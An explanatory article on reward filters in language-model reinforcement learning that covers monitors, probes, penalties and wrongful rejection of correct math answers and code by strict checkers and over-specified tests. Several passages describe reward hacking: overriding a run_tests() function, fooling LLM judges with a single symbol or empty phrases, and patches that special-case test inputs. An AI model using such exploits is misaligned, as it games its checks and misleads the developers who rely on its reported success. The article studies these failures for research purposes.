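# Reward filters that block gaming and also reject good work

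## What a reward filter does and how its mistakes are counted

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, an automatic check or a person gives it a numerical score called the reward, and an update makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it to improve a model's mathematics, programming and general reasoning after the model has learnt to predict text. The model in training is usually called the policy, which is formally a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A rollout is one output, or one full attempt at a task, sampled from the policy during training. The verifier is the program or model that determines whether a rollout earns the task reward. It may be a few lines of code that compare a final answer with an answer key, a set of tests that run a submitted program, or a second language model acting as a judge.

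*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of this training into four steps. The policy writes several rollouts for the same prompt, the verifier scores each one, the training code rescales each score against the others in the group, and the update raises the probability of rollouts that beat the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. The developer's intention enters only at the scoring step, so when the score differs from what the developer intended, the update follows the score.

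An exploit, or reward hack, is an output that earns reward without doing the task as the developer intended. For example, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, programming problems with a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. They mentioned in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check the program. If the submitted program defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one, so a program with a run_tests() that did nothing could earn the full 3.5 without solving the problem.

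A filter is any rule or model that removes, lowers or withholds reward in order to stop exploits. Some filters are part of the verifier, such as a checker that gives no reward unless the answer is in one exact form. Others run just after the verifier, such as a monitor, which is a separate program or model that looks for exploits among the rollouts. Wong and colleagues used two kinds of monitor, a language model that reads the output and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations.

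When a filter flags a rollout, the training code can apply a penalty, a veto or screening. A penalty lowers the reward. *hacktrace* (2026), a paper on detecting exploits in generated code, gives the penalized reward as R − λψ, where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of that score. A veto cancels the rollout's entire reward. Screening drops the rollout from the update, so the policy learns nothing from its reward.

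### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

An output is genuine if it does what the developer meant the task to require, whether or not the filter accepts it. A filter is right when it stops an exploit or lets a genuine output through. Its two possible mistakes are a missed exploit, which keeps its full reward, and a wrongful rejection, which is a genuine output that the filter rejects or penalises.

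Four measures summarise these counts. Filter precision is the share of flagged outputs that are exploits. Filter recall is the share of all exploits that the filter flags. The wrongful rejection rate is the share of genuine outputs that the filter rejects or penalises. The Youden index, J, combines both kinds of error a verifier can make. It is one minus the wrongful rejection rate, minus the rate at which the verifier accepts bad outputs. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier with a J of 0 gives no information about whether an output is good, and one with a negative J is more likely to reward a bad output than a good one. Rad and colleagues show that J also governs the speed and direction of learning.

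Real rollouts do not always fall into two classes. Many are honest failures, such as a program that attempts the problem and gets it wrong. These earn no task reward with or without a filter, although a penalty can still lower their reward. Papers differ on whether to include them when calculating how often a monitor flags innocent work. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models that learn to cheat on coding tasks, leaves them out. It sets each monitor's threshold to flag 2% of the episodes in which a model passed the original task before the training that rewarded cheating. One benchmark had 187 such episodes, so 2% is about four episodes.

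In the environment of Wong and colleagues, a program can solve the problem properly and also overwrite run_tests(). They label this "Correct; Attempted Reward Hacking", separately from plain exploits. The output is genuine by the definition above, so a monitor that flags it wrongly rejects it, but a developer who wants to discourage any tampering would count the same flag as a success.

### The same words with opposite meanings

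Papers on exploit detectors call an output "positive" when the detector flags it as cheating, while papers on verifiers call an output "positive" when the verifier accepts it as correct. Rejecting good work is therefore a false positive in papers on detectors and a false negative in papers on verifiers.

| What happened | Term used here | Detector papers | Verifier papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter stops an exploit | caught exploit | true positive | true negative |
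| Filter lets an exploit through | missed exploit | false negative | false positive |
| Filter stops a genuine output | wrongful rejection | false positive | false negative |
| Filter lets a genuine output through | accepted genuine output | true negative | true positive |

One problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) is to find the probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure. The answer key gives 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but a rule-based checker rejected it because it was not written as a fraction. The paper calls this a false negative, and *TinyV* (2025), which trains a small model to recover such answers, uses the term the same way. Wong and colleagues would call it a false positive if a cheating monitor had flagged the same answer.

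"Precision" and "recall" also flip in meaning, and this confusion can do more damage because both readings sound sensible. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, report that rule-based mathematics checkers have precision above 99% and an average recall of 86%. This means that almost every answer the checkers accept is correct, but they wrongly reject an average of 14% of correct answers. Someone used to detector papers would instead think that the checkers almost never flag innocent work and miss 14% of exploits.

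From here on, "filter precision" and "filter recall" refer to detecting exploits, as they do in detector papers. "Wrongful rejection" and "missed exploit" replace "false positive" and "false negative", which detector and verifier papers use differently. Figures from verifier papers are converted to these terms.

The error rate also depends on the denominator. The treasure-island paper found that its rule checker wrongly rejected 52 of 500 items, and it reports the rate as 10.4%. That figure divides by all 500 items, including those the model got wrong. The wrongful rejection rate divides by correct answers only, so it must be higher.

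### Why precision depends on how common exploits are

Suppose a filter catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of genuine outputs and, for simplicity, that every rollout is one or the other. Take 1,000 rollouts from early in training, when 2% are exploits. The filter flags 18 of the 20 exploits and 49 of the 980 genuine outputs, so filter precision is 18 out of 67, or about 27%. Now take 1,000 rollouts from later in training, when 60% are exploits. The same filter flags 540 exploits and 20 genuine outputs, for a precision of about 96%.

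The filter performs the same in both batches, with a J of 0.85 and a 5% risk of rejecting a genuine output. But a developer who read the flagged rollouts in the first batch would find nearly three in four of them innocent and might well switch the filter off, while in the second batch it would look excellent. Both situations can occur within a single run. In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, every run on the standard problem set without a filter reached a point where exploits outnumbered correct answers. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the share of exploits.

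Developers can also move the threshold at which a monitor raises a flag, which trades one error for the other. Wong and colleagues tested one probe on their coding task at three settings:

| Threshold set for a wrongful flag rate of | Wrongful flags on the coding task | Filter recall | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% | 0.12 |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% | 0.48 |

The thresholds were chosen on examples of deception unrelated to the coding problems, and the intended rates did not carry over. At the loosest setting, the probe flagged innocent rollouts about four times as often as planned. J (here, recall minus the wrongful flag rate) is still highest at that setting, because J weights a percentage point of either error equally. In a batch of 1,000 rollouts with 2% exploits, that setting would flag about 389 innocent rollouts to catch about 18 exploits. Whether that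 is acceptable depends on what a flag does to an innocent rollout.

### What a wrongful rejection does to the update

Most of the language-model experiments in this field use a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second large model alongside the policy to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and takes the average reward of a group of rollouts for the same prompt as the yardstick. For rollout i in a group with rewards r, the method computes an advantage:

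Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

For example, a group might contain eight rollouts for one mathematics problem, four correct with reward 1 and four wrong with reward 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A filter then wrongly flags one of the correct rollouts. The table shows how each treatment changes the whole group. It uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of rollouts; dividing by one less would shrink every figure by 6 or 7%.

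| Treatment | Flagged correct rollout | Three other correct rollouts | Four wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Reward set to 0 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Reward set to −1 | −1.89 | +1.13 | −0.38 |
| Screening | no contribution | +1.15 | −0.87 |

A veto sets the reward to 0. The default penalty used by Wong and colleagues does the same to a correct solution because it equals the reward for a correct answer, so a wrongly flagged solution scores the same as a wrong one. They also tried doubling the penalty, which sets the reward to −1. The update then pushes against the flagged correct solution about five times as hard as against each of the four wrong ones. With a penalty of half the correctness reward, the flagged solution would keep a small positive advantage of about 0.13.

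Screening leaves the flagged rollout out of the mean and standard deviation, which are computed from the other seven rewards. Wong and colleagues implement it this way. The flagged rollout's reward has no effect, but a separate term that keeps the policy close to its starting point still applies to its text. Each dropped rollout makes the batch smaller, and heavy screening can leave groups in which all remaining rewards are equal, so there is nothing to learn from them. Measured comparisons of penalties with screening disagree on which is better.

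The effect of one mistake also depends on the rest of the group. If only one of the eight rollouts is correct, its advantage is +2.65. Vetoing it leaves all eight rewards at zero, so the policy learns nothing from a hard problem that it solved only once. If all eight are correct, the group should produce no update, but vetoing one gives it an advantage of −2.65. A policy that is good at a task is therefore more exposed to this second kind of damage than a mediocre one.

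### Two different costs

A filter's mistakes can do harm in two ways. The filter can reject genuine outputs, which a developer can count once someone has labelled a sample of rollouts. It can also lower the true reward after training, meaning performance on the intended task as measured by a check that the policy does not train on. To measure that loss, the developer has to finish the run and compare it with another. Wong and colleagues train a comparison model in the same environment with the loophole closed, and *hacktrace* counts honest passes with a hidden set of checks.

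In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that a verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set predicts the direction of training only coarsely. One answer checker classified answers far more accurately than another but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Huang and colleagues found that some checkers fine-tuned to classify answers better were easier to exploit during training.

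The eight-rollout group shows part of the reason. Even after the veto, its four correct rollouts have an average advantage of +0.77, against −0.77 for the wrong ones, so the update still favours correct answers. The effect of a 5% wrongful rejection rate can also depend on which solutions are rejected. If the rejections are random, each kind of good solution loses a little reward and most of the training signal remains. If they all fall on one unusual but valid method, that method loses its reward every time and the policy learns to abandon it. Gupta and Joshi report that in controlled experiments, random errors mostly slowed learning, while wrongful rejections that covered a whole domain of questions made progress plateau.

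## Strict answer checkers in mathematics

Many mathematics problems have a short final answer that a program can compare with an answer key. Earlier training from human feedback relied on a learned reward model, a neural network that predicts which outputs people prefer, and policies optimised hard against such a model eventually produced outputs that it overrated. The Chinese company DeepSeek used rules to score answers when it trained DeepSeek-R1, its 2025 reasoning model, and Gupta and Joshi cite resistance to gaming as a reason for that choice. Most open reasoning models are now trained the same way. The paper on PRIME, a training method whose answer checker many later projects reuse, even calls exact matching unhackable.

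Rule-based checkers do rarely accept a wrong answer. Their mistakes fall almost entirely on correct answers in an unexpected form.

### From a written solution to a reward

A typical checker extracts the answer, normalises it and compares it with the key. The prompt instructs the policy to put its final result inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a box around an expression. The checker reads only the last box, so a correct solution that gives its answer in an ordinary sentence instead gets no reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, the choice of extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

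Popular checkers differ most in normalisation, which converts the extracted answer and the answer key to a common form. Of the three that Huang and colleagues tested, the one in the training library verl mostly compares strings. The other two, Qwen-Math and Hugging Face's Math-Verify, parse the LaTeX, so they can match different strings that describe the same expression. However, the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that parsing the answer key directly can change the expression, and that Math-Verify can fail on non-standard formatting or on problems with several answers. The Skywork developers inspected several checkers by hand and dropped two.

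The comparison then gives a reward of 1 or 0. If the key is "1/2" and the policy writes "0.5", a string comparison gives 0, while a checker that reads both as numbers gives 1. To recognize other equivalences, a checker needs knowledge of the question. Huang and colleagues give the examples of 0.5π and 90° in a geometry problem, and "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A developer can write a rule for each case, but there are many. *TinyV* sorts the causes of wrongful rejection into seven classes and 31 subcategories. The most common cause is ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting, such as a missing space, and then notation, such as an interval where the key has an inequality.

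### How many correct answers the rules reject

Huang and colleagues measured how often strict checkers rejected correct answers, using 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the responses, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Gupta and Joshi put the average rates in the paper at 7% to 14%, so the 14% mentioned earlier is the high end. The rate reached 22% on Skywork-OR1, a harder dataset. On a set of general science questions, Math-Verify rejected 53% of correct answers.

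Math-Verify rejected an average of 8% of correct answers from two strong models that write long chains of reasoning, a clearly higher rate than for weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that the hard questions only strong models can solve often have answers that are hard to check. A checker that looks adequate at the start of training may therefore do worse as the model improves.

*TinyV* used two language models to regrade 226,000 responses that the PRIME checker had rejected. Both models judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, which is different from the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. The study sampled four responses for each of about 250,000 problems, so the checker accepted at most about 774,000. That implies it rejected roughly 10% or more of the correct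 answers, which is in line with the other measurements.

The settings of a checker can matter as much as the choice of checker. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that tested four configurations of common checkers on rewritten answers, each provably equivalent to the original. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of the same library gave different results on 49.9% of them. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures on the formats it was supposed to handle. A paper that names only the library it used therefore leaves its checker's wrongful rejection rate largely unknown.

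During training, these errors tend to cluster by problem. Eight rollouts for one problem often give the same answer in the same form, so the checker may reject them all. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within a group, where 0 means the failures are unrelated, although some of this may come from problems that are hard for every rollout. In the early training runs of *TinyV*, the PRIME checker found no correct rollout for 50% of problems, compared with 35% for the language-model graders. In the remaining 15% of problems, where only the graders found a correct rollout, the policy had solved the problem at least once but learned nothing from it. These problems are some of the most useful for training because the policy could only just solve them.

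### Language models as judges

A language model can recognise that 180 minutes is three hours without a special rule. The trouble is that it may also accept answers that are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, by Cai and colleagues, compares the two kinds of checker on 500 answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B to MATH-500, a subset of MATH:

| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
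|---|---|---|
| Rules | 52 (10.4% of all answers) | 0 |
| Language model | 81 (16.2%) | 168 (33.6%) |

The language model did worse on both counts. The percentages are again out of all 500 answers. The paper puts this model's accuracy on MATH-500 at 52% before training. If 260 of the 500 answers were correct, the rules had a Youden index of 0.80 and the language model had one of about −0.01. With these error counts, the language model's index could not exceed 0.04, however many answers were correct, so it was close to useless as a judge on this sample.

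Cai and colleagues trained four models with each type of reward, and all four had lower average scores when trained with the language-model judge than with the rules. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 29.6% across six mathematics benchmarks with the judge and 41.1% with the rules. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7% after training with the judge.

Even a more accurate judge can cause trouble, because training can steer the policy toward whatever errors the judge still makes. Some judges approve answers that contain almost nothing, such as a single symbol or a stock phrase that introduces reasoning with none after it. Gupta and Joshi report that, on average, Llama-3-70B approved such answers 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. In one training run with a susceptible judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became one such phrase.

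Huang and colleagues saw a similar failure after fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recognise correct answers that the rules had missed. Fine-tuning raised the share it recovered from 49% to 62%. When they used the model in training, its rewards tracked GPT-4o's judgements for about 450 steps, then rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores fell. The policy had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening bracket, or long stretches of gibberish.

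The judge's design made a large difference. The fine-tuned model was generative, meaning it wrote out some reasoning before its verdict, and a misleading answer can steer that reasoning. xVerify, a family of small models trained to check answers, gives its verdict directly. Huang and colleagues tested a range of judges on 13 types of empty or misleading answer, and xVerify's 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1% in the categories they report in detail. Its rewards also stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout a training run. This is good evidence that a model-based checker can resist gaming, but it comes from one 7-billion-parameter policy, and a stronger policy might find weaknesses that this one missed.

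### Checking only the rejected answers

Since strict rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, a developer can keep every acceptance and send only the rejected answers to a language model for a second check. This takes fewer model calls than judging every answer, and the model cannot overturn a correct acceptance.

For the second check, *TinyV* uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 159,000 examples, split evenly between correct and incorrect answers. The model takes the question, the answer key and the policy's answer, and outputs "True" or "False". The researchers also tried a version that reasons before it answers, but it was too slow for training. The basic version added 6% to the computation.

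The average gains were 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the improvement came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark the researchers built from 250 questions whose answers are hard to check:

| Model and reward | HardVerify-Math | Average of MATH, AMC and Olympiad |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules and second check | 68.7% | 49.7% |
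| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules and second check | 69.1% | 56.9% |

On the three ordinary benchmarks, the gain was only 0.2 points for one model and 1.6 for the other. This may be partly because the researchers scored those benchmarks with the rule-based checker, which still marked correct answers wrong if they were in an unfamiliar form. They graded HardVerify-Math with a language model instead. They also chose training questions on which the rules were known to fail, which probably makes the second check look more useful than it would be on a typical dataset.

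Huang and colleagues built a similar hybrid using a general-purpose reasoning model of the same size, without extra fine-tuning. On fixed examples, the share of correct answers accepted rose by about 3 percentage points, and over 98% of accepted answers were still correct. Using the hybrid in training raised the average score over six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%, but training took 25.7% longer. The gain was larger, at 3.6 points, on the general science questions, where the rules reject far more correct answers.

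The first stage offers little protection against gaming, however, because an empty answer that the rules reject then goes to the language model. The judge in the successful hybrid accepted 23.6% of the empty-symbol answers that Huang and colleagues tried on it, but the policy never exploited this during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the loophole. Gupta and Joshi point out that *TinyV* does not report how often its model accepts wrong answers.

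### Appeals and a corrected gradient

Cai and colleagues send only a random tenth of rejected answers to a second check, which they call an appeal. Answers that pass receive the reward, and the pass rate is used to estimate what share of correct answers the rules reject. Suppose the rules accept 400 answers and reject 600, and 10 of the 60 appealed answers pass. Scaling up by ten gives about 100 wrongful rejections among 500 correct answers, a rate of 20%. The estimate assumes that every answer the rules accept is correct, which is nearly true, and that the second checker is right, which is less certain. If the second checker is too lenient, the estimate will be too high.

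The training code then uses the estimated rate, ρ₁, to change the weight of each rollout in the update. This is the forward correction:

w = r − (1 − ρ₁)

Here r is the checker's reward, either 1 or 0. At a wrongful rejection rate of 20%, an accepted answer gets a weight of +0.2 and a rejected one gets −0.8. A correct answer is accepted 80% of the time, so its average weight is zero. A wrong answer that the rules never accept always gets −0.8. The update therefore makes wrong answers less likely and, on average, does not directly change the probability of correct ones. Because the probabilities of all outputs must add up to one, correct answers gain the probability that wrong answers lose.

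Cai and colleagues also derive a backward correction, which replaces the reward itself with an unbiased estimate of what a perfect checker would have given:

r̂ = (r − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

The new term, ρ₀, is the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers, so the denominator is the Youden index. Dividing by a small index magnifies random variation. The method also needs estimates of both error rates, while the forward version needs only one.

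GRPO's usual normalization cancels both corrections. The forward weights for acceptance and rejection differ by exactly 1, as the original rewards do, so subtracting the group average removes the correction completely. The backward correction widens that gap, but dividing by the standard deviation reverses this. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the normalization and use the corrected weights directly in the update.

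The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks with real checker errors:

| Model | Before training | Rules | Rules and appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

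The full method beat the rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals alone did worse than the rules for three of the four models, which is surprising given the results of *TinyV* and Huang and colleagues. One possible reason is that, with a 10% sample, two rollouts may give the same correct answer in the same rejected form and only one may get an appeal. Another is that mistaken appeals would reward some wrong answers. The paper does not distinguish between these explanations. When each model had eight attempts at a problem, the full method beat the rules for only two models and did slightly worse for the other two.

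Cai and colleagues also added artificial errors to the rewards. When the errors were random, both corrections brought performance close to the level reached with clean rewards. In a harsher test, the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Without a correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 17.6%, lower than before training. It scored 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. These gains are far larger than those with real errors, probably in part because real rule-based checkers accept so few wrong answers.

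It is less clear why the forward correction works. Its weight differs from the ordinary reward only by a constant, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that adding a constant has no effect on average in an idealised version of the update. The benefit must come from practical details, such as small groups, limits on the size of each update and the removal of GRPO's group average. When the true wrongful rejection rate was 20%, varying the estimate between 10% and 30% changed performance little. The method therefore works with a rough estimate, but this also suggests that the estimate's accuracy may not be the main source of the gain.

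Gupta and Joshi describe a related method by El Mansouri and colleagues that gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics with learned reward models. They also report that the forward correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. They found no test of either method against errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

### Why a much better checker may add less than a point

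Gupta and Joshi report a gain of only 0.8 points from replacing Math-Verify with xVerify as the reward. Huang and colleagues looked at responses that Math-Verify had not accepted and found that the 3-billion-parameter xVerify recovered 78% of the correct ones. Of the answers xVerify accepted, 90% were correct.

As in the eight-rollout example, the update still favours correct answers when the checker wrongly rejects some of them, and at realistic error rates it is only slightly weaker. Suppose half of a large group of rollouts are correct. With a perfect checker, the average advantages of correct and wrong rollouts differ by 2.0. If the checker rejects a random 14% of the correct rollouts, they differ by about 1.74. Longer training can largely make up for this loss of about 13%, so a perfect checker would add little if the errors were random.

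*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained models with rule-based and model-based checkers and found that a strong model-based checker mattered much more when answers were harder to verify. The paper notes that the popular training set DeepScaleR contains many plain numerical answers from competitions, which both kinds of checker can handle.

Policies can also adapt to the checker. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to add a box to their answers to pass Math-Verify. If a policy settles on a form that the rules accept, a better checker has fewer mistakes left to fix. But this adaptation is far from complete, since an average of about 20% of rollouts were still wrongly rejected in the training runs of *TinyV*.

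The 0.8-point figure may not hold everywhere. When Huang and colleagues trained a model with xVerify, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students, reached 21.7%, while the best run with rules alone reached 15.3%. But this is a single small benchmark, and the difference could be smaller on others.

Developers can avoid many wrongful rejections by training only on questions with simple answers, but the resulting model can perform worse. *TinyV* compared training on 5,000 easily checked DeepScaleR questions with training on 5,000 questions that had caused wrongful rejections, using the same rule-based checker for both. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math after training on the first set and 58.6% after training on the second, even though the checker kept rejecting some of its correct answers to the second set.

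## Tests that reject correct programs

Two correct programs may share almost no lines of code, so developers judge a program by what it does instead of comparing it with an answer key. A unit test is a short piece of code that calls part of a program with a known input and checks the result. During training, a suite of these tests runs on each rollout, and the rollout usually earns the reward only if it passes every test.

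Many training tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and follow the pattern of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark. Each task has an issue, which is a report of a bug or missing feature, and a copy of the project's code from before the fix. The model reads both and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. It does not see the tests, which come from the project's own fix, known as the reference patch. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others already pass and show whether the patch has broken anything.

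The builders of these collections usually check only that the old code fails the tests and the reference patch passes them. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, this shows that a policy can earn the reward, but not that every correct patch earns it or that only correct patches do.

### A correct patch that fails

Suppose an issue says that `average([])` crashes with a ZeroDivisionError and should raise a ValueError instead. The policy submits this (invented) patch:

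```python
def average(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        raise ValueError("cannot average an empty list")
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The patch fixes the bug. But the author of the reference patch used a different error message, and the hidden test looks for it:

```python
def test_empty_list():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="empty input"):
        average([])
```

The policy's message does not contain "empty input", so the test fails and the patch receives no reward. Nothing in the issue indicated that the message had to include those words.

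A test suite can be too strict about incidental details and also too loose about the behaviour that matters. Suppose the only other test in this example checks that `average([2, 4])` returns 3. A program that raises the expected error for an empty list and returns 3 for every other list would earn the full reward. The two tests would then reject a correct patch and accept a useless one. Testing more lists of numbers would stop the exploit without affecting the correct patch. Removing the check on the error message would let the correct patch pass and make cheating hardly any easier.

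Real test suites have similar gaps. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench tasks without fixing the issue. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 or 29 in each of three runs. One patch changed some security settings only for the exact file names in the test. These rates probably overstate the risk in training, because the models saw some of the tests and part of the reference patch. When Rajan withheld the reference patch, the newer model's success rate fell from 58% to 32%.

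### Audits of two benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that OpenAI released in 2024, after engineers had screened out those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. OpenAI warned at the time that the original tests were often too specific, and the screening missed many of these tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

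| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests enforce particular implementation details | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws in the tests or description | 5.1% |
| Total | 59.4% |

OpenAI describes the whole 59.4% as problems whose tests reject correct solutions. The first two rows, which total 54.3%, clearly fit that description, but the third is a mixture. The rate applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where bad tests are likely to be more common. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the flawed ones would make up about 16% of the full set.

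In one example, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name. A patch that implements the same function under a different name fails as soon as the tests load. In another example, the reference patch fixes three bugs, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. In the second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, and a panel of engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. These totals include tasks whose main flaw is that their tests let incomplete patches pass, which made up 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers.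 In the other broken tasks, roughly 23% to 25% of the benchmark (170 to 180 tasks), a correct patch can fail because the tests are too strict or the description is incomplete or misleading. This estimate is rough because a task can have several flaws.

A later review of the same 731 tasks gives a similar figure. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or discarded 480 tasks and counted each under its main defect:

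| Main defect | Tasks | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests check something the description leaves out | 141 | Correct patches fail |
| Description contradicts the tests | 15 | Correct patches fail |
| Fault in the grading program or its environment | 247 | Correct patches can fail |
| Tests miss part of the task | 34 | Incomplete patches pass |
| Description gives away part of the solution | 22 | Task is too easy |
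| Other | 21 | Mixed |

The first two rows cover 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark. We cannot tell from the third row how often a correct patch had failed, because most of the repairs in it only changed grading files, for example to stop unrelated tests from running.

Dan and colleagues checked directly for wrongful rejections. After one engineer edited a task description, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the new text. The edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The engineers spent 404 hours on the review. They did not write new tests for tasks whose existing tests were weak. Rajan later attacked 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark and found exploits for 23. In one exploit, a program that was supposed to rewrite queries only looked up the 16 queries in the tests.

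### What over-specified tests teach

A wrongful rejection on a benchmark only lowers a model's score, but in training it also changes what the model learns. Zhang and colleagues studied this with SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built the same way as SWE-bench.

The researchers had Claude and GPT models compare each check in the tests with the issue. If either model flagged a check as possibly unfair, coding agents wrote an alternative patch that followed the issue but differed on the detail being checked. The researchers counted a task as flawed only if its tests rejected such a patch, which happened in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%). This figure relies on the models' judgment of which alternatives were reasonable. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 45 of the suspect checks and agreed that 33 depended on something the issue and code left open, so the true rate may be somewhat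 lower.

The researchers then used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 512 of the original tasks. Of the tasks the model never solved before training, 74% were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The flawed tasks it never solved did little direct damage, because groups in which every attempt scored zero produced no updates. The flawed tasks it sometimes solved supplied almost 20% of the groups the model learned from.

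One of these tasks was to add a warning that a feature would be withdrawn, with no wording specified. The hidden test required the exact sentence from the reference patch. In one group of eight rollouts, all added a warning, but only two reproduced the sentence and passed. Four others failed only because of the wording. Under the GRPO formula given earlier, the two that passed would have an advantage of +1.73 and the rest −0.58. The update therefore pushes the policy towards the project's original sentence, which it could produce only by a lucky guess or from having seen the code before.

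Some models have memorized details that tests require but task descriptions omit. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests used a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that introduced it. Over-specified tests may thus reward memory of a public project as well as programming skill.

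Zhang and colleagues compared the original tasks with an equally large set of audited tasks of similar difficulty. The table gives the share of new tasks solved, averaged over three training runs:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
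| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with added tests against exploits | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks gave gains of 2.4 and 2.7 points over training on the original ones. Replacing the tasks that the model never solved, a common filter that takes far fewer resources, did not help on average. This filter removes many flawed tasks, but most of them were producing no updates.

Part of the gain may have come from the hard tasks in the audited set, which the policy could solve, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of removing misleading rewards. The scores of individual runs also overlapped on each benchmark, but when the two benchmarks are averaged, every run on audited tasks improved more than every run on original tasks. This is fairly good evidence that wrongful rejections hurt training, at least for a small model on this collection.

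### Extra tests written by language models

An obvious way to stop exploits is to add tests, which a language model can write easily. In an experiment by Rajan, cited in Gupta and Joshi's survey, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 111 tests for 11 tasks that seemed to accept exploits. Of the 105 tests that ran to a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch, so using them as rewards would have rejected a known correct solution.

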